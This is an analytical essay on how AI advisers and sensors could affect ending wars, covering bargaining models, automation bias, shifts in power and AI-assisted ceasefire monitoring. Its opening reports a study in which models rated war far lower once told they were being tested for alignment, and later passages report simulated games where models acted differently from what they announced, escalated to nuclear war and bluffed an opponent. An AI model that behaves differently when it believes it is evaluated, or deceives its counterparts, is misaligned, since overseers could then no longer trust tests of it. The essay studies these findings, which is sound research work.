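Chupilkin had 20 models each play a national leader deciding whether to start a war. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to go to war from 0 to 100, ten times per scenario. It then repeated the ratings with an added opening sentence stating that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Across all 12,800 ratings, the added sentence lowered the average from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's average fell.

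The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. This was mainly because models gave less weight to success and domestic support; the evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths was weak. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive, and points out that the sentence was unusually direct. Still, a defence ministry that tested a system openly could misjudge how it would weigh the chance of victory in use.

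### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats this bias as a greater danger than the technology itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concludes that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

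How prone people are to automation bias seems to depend on how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The results strongly supported their hypothesis that people who know least about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and the bias levels off among those who know a lot.

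*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the American public and had a more accurate view of AI. It describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the findings suggest training could help, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today. The president or prime minister who decides whether to accept a settlement may have had no such training.

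There is also evidence that people trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. An experienced general could easily do the same. But participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, so they checked least carefully where a confident error would do the most damage.

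When AI assessments are opaque, it is less reassuring that a human will make the final decision. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear powers have promised in some form to leave any nuclear launch decision to people. Erskine and Miller accept that this is necessary, but warn that a leader who can neither understand nor check an AI system's output may merely endorse it. They are mainly concerned with decisions to start wars and use nuclear weapons, but a leader deciding whether to fight for another year would face the same difficulty.

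### Deception and unreadable opponents

A government may also be unaware that an enemy has tampered with the data its systems receive. Whether this leads to war depends on whether the deception makes the enemy look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose again that A starts out 60 per cent sure that B is weak, and that A's system is normally right 90 per cent of the time. If decoys make four in five weak Bs look strong and A suspects nothing, A will demand 45 from most of them and get less than it could have, but the risk of war stays at 4 per cent. If A finds out about the decoys, the risk rises to 40 per cent, as in the earlier decoy example, because A stops acting on any finding that B is strong.

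The danger is greater when a strong B hides its forces in the hope of winning by surprise. If half of strong Bs managed this without A suspecting, A would demand 75 from them and from the one in ten of the other strong Bs that its system misreads. The risk of war would be 22 per cent. An enemy could also corrupt the data from which a system learns. Erskine and Miller describe how Deeks, in the special issue, imagines a "Poisoned System" that starts a war by mistake.

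Past behaviour can mislead a system that relies on it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and its opponents came to expect this. In two games with a deadline, Gemini cited this record and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, and a rule simulating accidents escalated both to all-out nuclear war. In one of these games, Gemini had written that the empty threats might conceal a real strike, but its forecast did not reflect this. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 meant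 to mislead anyone.

The models also misread each other's intentions. Once nuclear weapons were involved, Claude often went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement or a lack of control, whereas Payne considers it a deliberate strategy. Simulated accidents added to the misreading, because only the side that had one knew it was accidental. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

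People also struggle to read each other, but they can draw on what they know of human fear and restraint. Erskine and Miller argue that states rely on this knowledge to judge whether an enemy will fight, and that it may be unreliable when machines shape the enemy's decisions. In another of Deeks's scenarios, an underwater drone cannot interpret a warning shot. During a war, a pause in attacks could signal interest in peace or result from a software update. Inspecting the enemy's system would not settle the question, even if the enemy allowed it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

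In the bargaining model, unreliable machine advice makes a refusal weaker evidence of strength. Suppose A is 60 per cent sure that B is weak and demands 75. If only a strong B refuses, a refusal proves that B is strong. If faulty advice also leads one in five weak Bs to refuse, the risk of fighting rises from 40 to 52 per cent, and a refusal leaves A only 77 per cent sure that B is strong. A would still lower its next demand, and would keep demanding 75 only if more than five in nine weak Bs refused by mistake. Occasional machine errors would therefore cause some needless fighting without stopping A from learning from refusals.

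### Models that would not concede

Most settlements require concessions, so it matters whether an AI would ever recommend one. In Payne's games, the models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they never chose any. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

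The rules of the game offer another explanation. A game ended when one side gained enough territory or surrendered, when both launched all-out nuclear attacks, or when the turns ran out. Whatever one side gained, the other lost, and they could not sign a treaty, so a concession would have brought a model closer to defeat without securing peace.

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) gave models more ways to stop fighting. Fifteen models played 54 two-player matches on a small map, each trying to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. They could see only part of the map, and the other side's uranium stock was always hidden. They accepted 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers.

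The scoring explains much of this. A win earned 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing, and peace counted as a draw, so it made sense for a player to refuse peace whenever its chance of winning was above one-third. Two players with accurate estimates could not both put their chances below one-third unless they expected to destroy each other or run out of time, and no match ended in either way. Fighting on was worth 3 points to the two players together, while peace was worth only 2. In the bargaining model, peace is worth more to the two sides together than war, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over.

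Ceasefires had a different drawback, because they stopped conventional attacks for three turns but let both sides keep working on a bomb, which could give a rival time to finish. In the one case where a model accepted peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed to launch, when it had only 24. GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted the draw. The bluff worked, but DeepSeek may have given up a win that was about a turn away.

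Games like these can disprove the claim that a model always counsels restraint. They can also show that its advice depends on factors that shouldn't matter, or changes sharply with the circumstances. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, mostly because it became far more willing to escalate. A government that had tested it only without a deadline would have had a poor idea of how it would behave when an ultimatum was about to expire.

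The games can't show how often a model would advise a government to reject a real settlement. The models in both sets of games played the leader or commander, not an adviser whom people could question. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) finds that systematic comparisons between models and human decision-makers in realistic geopolitical simulations are still scarce. A better test would give people and models the same decisions in a game where peace is worth more to the two sides combined than fighting.

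### Correcting the errors

Human judgement is a low standard for AI to beat. Renic, who opposes relying on AI in decisions about war, concedes that leaders have always tended to overestimate their chances of victory and underestimate their likely losses. Revenge, fear and frustration have driven states into reckless wars, and an AI has no grievances of its own. In the same special issue, Vold argues that AI could help commanders narrow their options and make up for human fatigue.

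Renic replies that an AI may be as unreliable as a person, with errors that are harder to find and correct. A system that works from data may also give more weight to what can be counted. During the Vietnam War, American officials measured progress by the number of enemy dead and underestimated how long North Vietnam and the Vietcong would keep fighting. More accurate counts would not have corrected this misjudgment of the enemy's resolve.

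Renic also points out that success has no fixed meaning in war. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. This ambiguity could mislead two governments even if their AI systems made no errors. Suppose one system gives A an 80 per cent chance of keeping the ground it holds, and another gives B a 90 per cent chance of surviving as a state. Both forecasts can be right, because A can keep its ground while B survives. But if each government treated its figure as its chance of winning the whole dispute, the two would add up to 1.7, above the 1.25 at which a settlement becomes impossible.

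Consulting several systems would help if their errors were independent. If A relied on the majority verdict of three such systems, each right 90 per cent of the time, the verdict would be right 97.2 per cent of the time. If A started out 60 per cent sure that B was weak, the risk of war would fall from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the three had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 4 per cent and A would be overconfident in the result. Similarly, asking one system many times averages out chance variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

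Explanations might help A judge whether to believe an assessment, but they are not always reliable. Chupilkin cites research showing that a model's explanation can leave out the cue that changed its answer. In Payne's games, a model could describe a danger correctly and then make a forecast that ignored it. A leader may also need an explanation for political reasons. Erskine and Miller note that states have to justify a decision to keep fighting. A leader who accepted painful terms because of an opaque forecast could likewise struggle to defend them to the army or the public.

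A record of past forecasts would be most useful against a steady bias, since A could measure the error and subtract it. In the example where both systems are off by 15 points, only one side needs to do this to make a settlement possible. If A corrects its estimate from 0.75 to 0.6, it will accept 50, and B will concede up to 60 even if it doesn't correct its own bias. But if B had corrected its bias too, it would have conceded up to 75. A government that corrects its bias when its enemy doesn't can therefore get peace, but probably on worse terms than if both had.

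## Shifts in power and the fear that a settlement will be broken

Two governments could assess a war accurately, agree on who would win, and still be unable to stop fighting, because a settlement has to hold when the balance of power later changes. If A expects B to use a truce to rearm, A has to consider what B will demand once it is stronger, and whether A would do better to keep fighting while it has the advantage.

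### A truce that lets one side rearm

Powell's model shows how a large, rapid shift in power can prevent a settlement. Two states divide a stream of benefits each year, and neither can commit to how it will divide them in later years. Either can go to war at any time to try to secure a share by force, though war destroys some of the benefits. To avoid war, a state that is growing stronger has to offer its enemy at least as much as the enemy could get by fighting now. It can give up all of this year's benefits, but the enemy won't believe a promise of more in later years than the stronger state would then choose to give. If this year's benefits and the believable later ones are together worth less than fighting now, the enemy fights.

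The same reasoning applies to a war already under way. Suppose A and B are fighting over territory that will yield benefits worth 10 in the coming year and 90 after that. Fighting on is worth 50 to A and 25 to B, as before. A truce would let B rearm, which would cut A's chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.2. B can give A the whole 10 in the coming year. After that, B could expect 0.8 × 90 − 15 = 57 from a new war, so it would leave A at most 90 − 57 = 33. A can therefore get no more than 10 + 33 = 43 from peace, which is less than the 50 it expects from fighting, so it fights on.

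If the truce cut A's later chance only to 0.4, peace could give A up to 10 + 36 + 15 = 61, and a deal would be possible. The threshold for a deal is a later chance of about 0.28, where the most A can get from peace is 50.

Powell states this as a general condition. Let *M* be what the rising state can secure by fighting, *N* what its enemy can secure by fighting, *V* the total value of the benefits, and δ the weight both give to next year's benefits relative to this year's. Bargaining fails when δ*M*(next year) − *M*(now) is greater than *V* − *M*(now) − *N*(now). The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. In the example, without discounting, rearming raises what B can secure from 25 to 57, a gain of 32, while peace would save only 25.

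A slower shift gives A time to collect more of the benefits. Suppose the benefits arrive at 10 a year, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in equal steps over five years. B's odds improve each year, but less is left to fight over, so B could never get more than about 30 by fighting. A could then get as much as 70 from peace.

A's later bargaining position matters too. The figure of 43 assumes that A will get the most B would give up to avoid fighting. If B could instead dictate terms after rearming, it would leave A only the value of fighting a new war, or 18 − 10 = 8. A would then refuse any truce that cut its later chance of winning below about 0.56, so even a small shift could keep the war going.

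The example also assumes that fighting on prevents the shift. A truce is dangerous to A because it allows rearmament that fighting would have prevented, so if B can rearm almost as fast during the war, refusing a truce does A little good. Suppose B would probably grow stronger before A could defeat it, so that A's overall chance of winning the present war is only 0.4. Fighting on is then worth 30 to A, and a truce worth up to 43 looks better.

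### Strategic ground and armed peace

The terms of a settlement can themselves shift power, as Finland feared in 1939. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which each small concession adds only a little to the other side's strength, so the stronger side gains ground in many small steps and its opponent never finds it worthwhile to fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, causes a large enough jump in the stronger side's odds of winning. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits and the side giving up ground sets the terms, Powell's formula implies that the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. If the side gaining ground sets the terms, a much smaller jump can be enough. Conceding chip factories or large data centres could have the same effect if they contributed enough to military power, though this is conjecture.

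Powell also describes a commitment problem that can arise without a shift in power. Keeping an enemy deterred costs money every year, while a decisive victory would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or bring some form of dictatorship. Suppose an armed truce would cost A and B 30 between them, leaving only 70 to divide. A wants at least 50 and B at least 25, so no division would satisfy both. AI could lower the cost of deterrence by letting machines guard a front, or raise it if each side had to keep replacing its systems to match the other's.

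### How AI could change the size and speed of a shift

New software can spread through an army much faster than new tanks. During a truce of a few weeks, B might retrain its targeting system on data from the fighting and install it on every drone it owns. The balance of power would then shift before A had gained much from the truce. But B could also make this update during the war, and A could update its own systems too, so software makes a truce more dangerous only if B needs the pause to develop or test it.

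Factories are a clearer case, because a ceasefire would protect automated arms plants from bombing and could let B expand them in ways the bombing would have prevented. If machines also did much of the construction, B might add capacity in months that once took years to build. These effects of software and production are inferred from the bargaining model, not observed in a war.

Shifts in power may be less dramatic. Fearon, who set out the bargaining model thirty years earlier, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that there will almost always be a delay between an AI system's idea for a weapon and an army's use of it, because people still have to build factories, settle thousands of design decisions and train with the weapon. He suggests that the largest military gains may go to whoever uses AI to make an arms industry far more efficient, which depends heavily on how well a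 government can organise people. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time. This is less reassuring for a smaller country at war with a major power, unless an ally shares its technology.

### The argument over a decisive lead

The most alarming possibility is that one country builds AI so capable that no other country can resist it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A country with this advantage could ignore any earlier treaty because nobody could punish it. In Powell's terms, the coming shift would be so large that almost no promise could make up for it. Rivals would then have a reason to attack before the lead became decisive, even if they would gladly have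 accepted a share of the wealth the AI produced.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this danger seriously but give reasons to doubt that states would act on it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres could start a war between the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. Spies might steal the technology before the lead mattered much. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, as the United States risked it over Cuba in 1962.

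Fearon doubts that AI could produce such a lead over a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, an attacker would need to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles in one operation, with thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The defender could add decoys or move its submarines into lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon concludes that superior technology and a larger economy would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed country, and gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States.

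In the running example, nuclear weapons would limit how much A could lose by agreeing to a truce. If they let A keep at least 40 of the later 90 no matter how weak its army became, peace would be worth at least 10 + 40 = 50 to A, and A would no longer need to keep fighting out of fear of B's growth.

This argument is persuasive about the survival of nuclear powers, but many wars are fought over smaller stakes. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a country that has them. He compares this with the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. His argument therefore offers Russia more reassurance than Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and would have to face whatever Russia built during a ceasefire. Ukraine could take more reassurance from Fearon's guess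 that AI will help defenders more than attackers. If he is right, both sides could rearm during a truce without either becoming much better able to advance.

Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a lead in AI matter more than whether the lead exists. If a truce would really cut A's later chance of winning to 0.4, but A believes the figure is 0.2, A will keep fighting even though a deal worth up to 61 is available. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their AI can do to attract investment, and governments have little control over the resulting impressions. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to oversell its AI's military potential. Mueller also notes that a country that believes its rival is ahead will not necessarily attack. China, for example, might prefer to let American companies develop the technology first and then use it more effectively.

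AI advisers could add to the fear of falling behind. In all of Payne's games between a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But the scenario included the premise that the opportunity might not come again, as Claude noted when playing the rising power. The games therefore show that models reason this way when given that premise, which is weaker evidence than if they had identified a closing window themselves.

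A threatened state can also try to reduce the shift in power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States protect its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, instead of relying entirely on winning the AI race. The bargaining model supports this idea. If such preparations kept A's later chance of winning at 0.3 instead of 0.2, a truce could be worth up to 52 to A, and A could accept it without trusting B.

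### Why knowing about a coming shift doesn't help

Better information can correct an exaggerated fear, as in the case where A wrongly expects its chance to fall to 0.2, but it can't remove a justified one. If A and B both know that a truce will cut A's chance to 0.2, A still does better by fighting.

Information can even keep a war going. Suppose A thinks a truce is equally likely to cut its later odds to 0.2 or leave them at 0.6. Peace could give A up to 43 in the first case and 75 in the second, or 59 on average, so A would accept a truce. Then A learns from an AI system which case is true. Half the time, A learns that its odds would fall to 0.2 and keeps fighting, so the probability that the war continues rises from zero to 50 per cent. On average, A gains 3.5 from knowing and B loses 16.

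Without the information, A would agree to a truce if it put the probability of the shift below about 78 per cent. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar effect between great powers. They think disbelief in superintelligence may currently lower the risk of preventive war, and that a state would be especially likely to take drastic action if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Open monitoring of AI development could therefore calm a state that wrongly believed its rival was ahead, but alarm one that had not noticed its rival's real lead.

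If B plans to rearm, it has a reason to hide this, but hiding it helps bring about a settlement only if A doesn't already expect B to rearm. If A is 90 per cent sure that B will rearm, it will need evidence to the contrary before it stops fighting, and if B has no such plans, it has good reason to provide that evidence.

The weak rebels in Fearon's model of civil war have a different fear, that accepting an offer will invite new demands. The Athenian leader Pericles warned that giving in to Sparta would have this effect. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, test this idea in a model where one state can withdraw its offer after its opponent has accepted. They find that the state gains nothing by withdrawing it. In the original screening example, a B that accepts A's demand for 75 reveals that it is less resolved, but 75 is already the most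 that this B would concede. If A demands only 65, both kinds of B accept, so A learns nothing that would justify asking for more.

The result assumes that A can learn about B only from B's replies and that the balance of power stays the same. Fey and colleagues explain that Fearon's model reaches a gloomier conclusion because battles also provide information. AI-enabled intelligence might do the same during a truce. If A settled for 65 and its analysts later discovered that B was the less resolved kind, A could threaten to resume the war unless B raised its offer to 75. B might therefore refuse a truce if it expected A's intelligence to keep improving.

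### How a leading state could show restraint

A country that expects to pull ahead could try to convince its rivals that it will not exploit its lead. Patell and Guest model this with signalling games written with the United States in mind. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It can send a costly signal, after which its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

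Suppose that exploiting the advantage is worth 30 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, that it costs the rival 40, and that a preventive war costs each side 10. The four kinds of signal differ in when the leading state pays for them:

| Signal | When the leading state pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it exploits its lead | Peace is possible if the cost is at least 30 |
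| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Doesn't reassure the rival |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Doesn't reassure the rival |
| Reducible cost | At once, with repayment if it holds back | Peace is possible if the cost is at least 30 |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war. A restrained state would give up at most 10 to avoid a war that would leave it 10 worse off. An aggressive state would give up as much as 40, since avoiding the war would also let it exploit its lead. An aggressive state would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival can't use sunk costs to tell them apart. The same is true of instalment costs.

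With tied hands and reducible costs, by contrast, both kinds of state make the commitment, so the rival still can't tell them apart. But if the penalty is 30 or more, even an aggressive state gains nothing by exploiting its lead. The commitment could reveal an aggressive state only if that state would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use.

It may be hard to find a large enough penalty. A public promise constrains a government only if somebody will punish it for breaking its word, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish theirs for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States benefited. Foreign disapproval also wouldn't matter much to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Legal checks can have gaps too. A 2014 war powers bill defined significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week,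 which might not cover a quick strike by machines. And if AI made the leading state much richer, a deposit that looked enormous when paid could become trivial.

Intentions can also change. Suppose the rival is sure that the leading state is restrained today but fears it will become aggressive once it has the advantage. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival will hold back only if the probability of this change is at most the cost of war divided by the loss from being exploited, or 10/40 = 25 per cent here. They apply this limit to the case where both kinds of state tie their hands, but it fits better where a signal has revealed the state's intentions, because a penalty of 30 deters a state that has tied its hands whether or not its intentions change, unless the change also raises what it would gain.

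The same arithmetic gives some grounds for optimism, because even without a signal the rival will hold back if it thinks the chance of facing an aggressive state is 25 per cent or less. Patell and Guest argue that real governments would also doubt whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the United States would get one, so modest reassurance might be enough. If the rival expected to catch up eventually, the reassurance would not have to last forever.

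### From preventing wars to ending them

Sunk costs also fail to reassure A when the two sides are already at war. B might release prisoners or pay compensation when it signs a truce, but a B that planned to rearm and attack would do the same to gain time. A should give more weight to anything B would lose by attacking again.

Here too, the penalty needed to make a promise credible can be much smaller than the prize. In the rearmament example, A needs 50 from peace. B could give it 10 in the first year and promise 40 of the later 90, keeping 50 for itself. After rearming, B could expect 57 from a new war, so it would gain 7 by attacking. A penalty slightly above 7 would make the promise credible. If every year were instead divided 60–40 in A's favor, B would keep only 36 of the later 90, so the penalty would have to be above 21. In either case, someone would have to be able to impose the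 penalty, and A would need to know whether B was rearming.

The danger that intentions will change may be greater after a war than before one. Weisiger found that new leaders sometimes end wars their country is losing, so the government that signs a settlement may differ from the one that started the war, and its successor may differ again. Unlike confidence in a particular president, a penalty attached to the state would outlast a change of leader.

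Other results carry over less well. In Patell and Guest's games, a preventive attack always stops the leading state from gaining its advantage, whereas fighting on may not stop B from growing stronger. The games also have only one rising state, whereas after a real ceasefire both armies would probably rearm, and each might fear that the other would do it faster. Finally, the more hopeful results depend on the rival being unsure whether the leading state is aggressive. An invaded country may have little doubt that its enemy is aggressive, so it will need a guarantee that works even against an aggressive neighbour.

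## Verifying a ceasefire

A penalty can deter B from rearming or attacking again only if somebody can show that B has done so. Verification means finding out whether the parties are keeping an agreement, and for a ceasefire it takes four steps. The two sides must first agree on what counts as a violation. Somebody must then detect a suspected violation, work out who was responsible, and persuade those who can act on the finding to accept it. AI would probably help most with detection and least with acceptance, which depends on whether each side trusts whoever runs the system.

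### From an explosion to an accepted finding

If a drone crosses the ceasefire line, films a trench and flies home, whether that is a violation depends on the text of the agreement. *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites vague buffer zones as one reason the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 did not stop the fighting in eastern Ukraine. It says violations of a new truce are more likely to involve mass drone launches than tanks crossing a line, so an agreement that covered only ground movements would miss the most likely kind of violation.

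Monitors also need to know their goal. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* distinguishes a mission that tries to deter most violations from one that tolerates some violence while trying to calm the conflict. The two missions might need different staff and cover different areas.

A language model could test a draft agreement by inventing thousands of incidents and picking out those that the two sides' lawyers would interpret differently. This use is conjectural, and it would help only with accidental vagueness, since negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because they can't agree on anything more precise.

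The case for AI is stronger for detection. Satellites, drones and ground sensors record different traces of the same event, such as a flash, a plume of smoke or a tremor. Software can match these traces by time and place, so an analyst sees one explosion instead of three unrelated signals. It can also learn what is normal on a stretch of the front and flag changes, such as fuel trucks arriving at night at a depot that rarely gets any. Ukraine's army already combines data in a similar way for combat.

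Working out who broke a ceasefire can be harder than detecting an attack. As Fortna points out in *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004), the side under fire knows it has been attacked. But whoever broke the truce has an incentive to claim that the other side shot first, so a complaint from the victim proves little. Monitors then have to judge whether an attack was unprovoked or legitimate retaliation. AI could help them reconstruct the order of events from sound, radar and video, and perhaps show that a mortar on B's side fired four minutes before A's guns fired back.

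Staged incidents would be harder for monitors to attribute. *The consequences of the Paris Declaration*, from the Polish research institute PISM, warns that Russia could carry out false-flag operations and blame Ukraine. A common type of drone launched from woods near the ceasefire line could belong to either army, and either could use AI to fabricate a video of the launch. Monitors would therefore want footage from sensors that neither army controls.

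Even a correct finding that one side broke the truce achieves little if everyone who matters can dismiss it. Few governments would accept it just because an AI system put the probability at 93 per cent, so monitors would have to release enough images and recordings for other experts to reach the same conclusion.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low, because violations are rare compared with the harmless events that resemble them. Suppose sensors along a front record 10,000 events a day. Ten are violations, and the rest are harmless events such as tractors, thunder, hunters' shots and routine troop rotations. A detector that catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events will flag an average of 9.5 violations and about 100 harmless events (0.01 × 9,990) a day. Only about 9 per cent of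 its 109 or so daily alerts will be real.

The same detector's alerts are much more reliable when a truce is collapsing. If 1,000 of the 10,000 events were violations, it would flag 950 of them and 90 harmless events, so 91 per cent of its alerts would be real. Its alerts are least reliable when both sides are complying, because on a day with no violations it would still produce 100 alerts, all of them false.

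False alarms are dangerous because a truce depends on reciprocity. In Fortna's account, each side holds its fire as long as the other does and answers an attack promptly, so an accident or misunderstanding can start a cycle of retaliation. If the two armies received the raw alerts and answered one false alarm in twenty by firing a shell, they would add five real violations a day to the original ten, and each of those could provoke a reply. Commanders might instead learn to ignore the alerts, including the real ones.

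Flawed monitoring can significantly increase mistrust between the parties, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), and an early monitoring failure may discredit outside help in general. CSIS reports that most ceasefires suffer minor failures within ten days, which would leave a new monitoring system little time to learn what a normal day looks like.

Human review would remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 90 per cent of them and kept 95 per cent of the real alerts, about 19 alerts a day would remain, nearly half of them real. At half an hour each, checking each day's 109 alerts would take seven people working eight-hour shifts. Checking all 10,000 events without AI would take 625 people. The detector is useful even though most of its alerts are wrong, because it makes careful human review feasible. But reviewers who reject nearly five alerts for every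 one they confirm may start rejecting alerts too quickly.

A second sensor can help even more if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose a microphone has the same error rates as a camera, and monitors raise the alarm only when both report a violation. They will catch 90 per cent of violations (0.95 × 0.95) and wrongly flag 0.01 per cent of harmless events (0.01 × 0.01), or about one a day. Nine out of ten alarms will be real. The gain is much smaller if both sensors tend to mistake quarry blasting for artillery. If the microphone repeated half of the camera's false alarms, about 50 a day would remain, and only 15 per cent of alarms would be real.

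Monitors could also make the detector stricter. If it caught 70 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless events, it would produce about 17 alerts a day, of which 41 per cent would be real violations. It would miss three violations a day, which may be acceptable if they are stray shots.

A strict detector could still be good at spotting preparations for a major attack, which A has most reason to fear. A brigade getting ready to advance has to move fuel, ammunition, bridging equipment and field hospitals, and each movement is another chance to detect it. If the preparations produced ten separate events, each with a 70 per cent chance of detection, the chance of missing all ten would be about 6 in a million. This assumes that the misses are independent, which B would try to prevent, for example by moving everything under the same bank of cloud. B could also stage 10,000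 harmless but suspicious-looking events a day, which would double the false alarms and make its real violations harder to pick out.

### What monitors did for earlier truces

The best evidence that monitoring helps comes from missions that relied on people. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) found that the content of an agreement affects how long peace lasts, and singled out demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions that settle disputes. *Interstate Peacekeeping* separately estimates the effect of monitoring, which is not its own item on that list.

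That study covers 48 ceasefires between pairs of states from 1946 to 1997. Unarmed monitors were present in 26 cases and armed peacekeepers in another 8. After controlling for other influences on whether peace lasts, such as how decisively the war ended and how often the two states had clashed before, Fortna found that unarmed monitors reduced the risk of another war by 85 per cent and armed peacekeepers by 90 per cent. The size of the mission made no clear difference.

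Suppose that without monitors there is a 10 per cent risk of war in each year of peace. War would then return within ten years in 65 per cent of cases. If monitors cut this risk by 85 per cent, the annual figure would fall to about 1.6 per cent and the ten-year figure to about 15 per cent.

In the raw data, though, war resumed in more than half of the cases with peacekeepers or monitors, and in only a fifth of those without. Fortna's explanation is that missions tend to go where peace is fragile. They were more common after wars that ended in a draw, for example, and none followed wars in which one side was eliminated or the victor imposed a change of regime.

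This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result depend heavily on the controls. Fortna could not use a model that jointly estimates where missions go and what they achieve, partly because most of the factors that attract a mission also affect whether peace lasts. The sample has only 48 cases, and 19 of them come from the Arab-Israeli wars. Fortna also cites an earlier study by Suzanne Werner, in which outside enforcement was associated with a higher chance of renewed war, though Werner suspected that this too reflected where outsiders chose to get involved.

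Another problem with applying the 85 per cent figure to AI is that Fortna's monitors did much more than watch. They met local commanders after skirmishes, arranged for both sides to pull their troops back, and gave governments a way to complain instead of retaliating. Fortna thinks that preventing and containing accidents may have been the most important thing they did. No monitors went to the border between China and Vietnam after their 1979 war, and skirmishes there grew into fighting that killed about 3,000 people. A network of drones could have recorded every skirmish without giving either side a reason to stop.

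Sensors might also help states signal peaceful intentions, another function that Fortna describes. A state that plans to attack again has more to lose by admitting monitors than one that doesn't, so consenting to them can be a costly signal. The signal would be stronger if AI made a surprise attack more difficult.

### The plans for Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a Special Monitoring Mission in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. PISM concludes from the mission's record that Russia will keep breaking any truce unless the United States guarantees clear sanctions for violations. CSIS notes that Ukraine accuses Russia of violating 25 ceasefires since 2014, and that the second Minsk agreement only slowed the fighting. On this reading, the main weakness was the response to reported violations, which better sensors alone would not have fixed. But nobody knows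 how much worse the fighting would have been without the mission. The Loop argues that any successor will still need civilian monitors.

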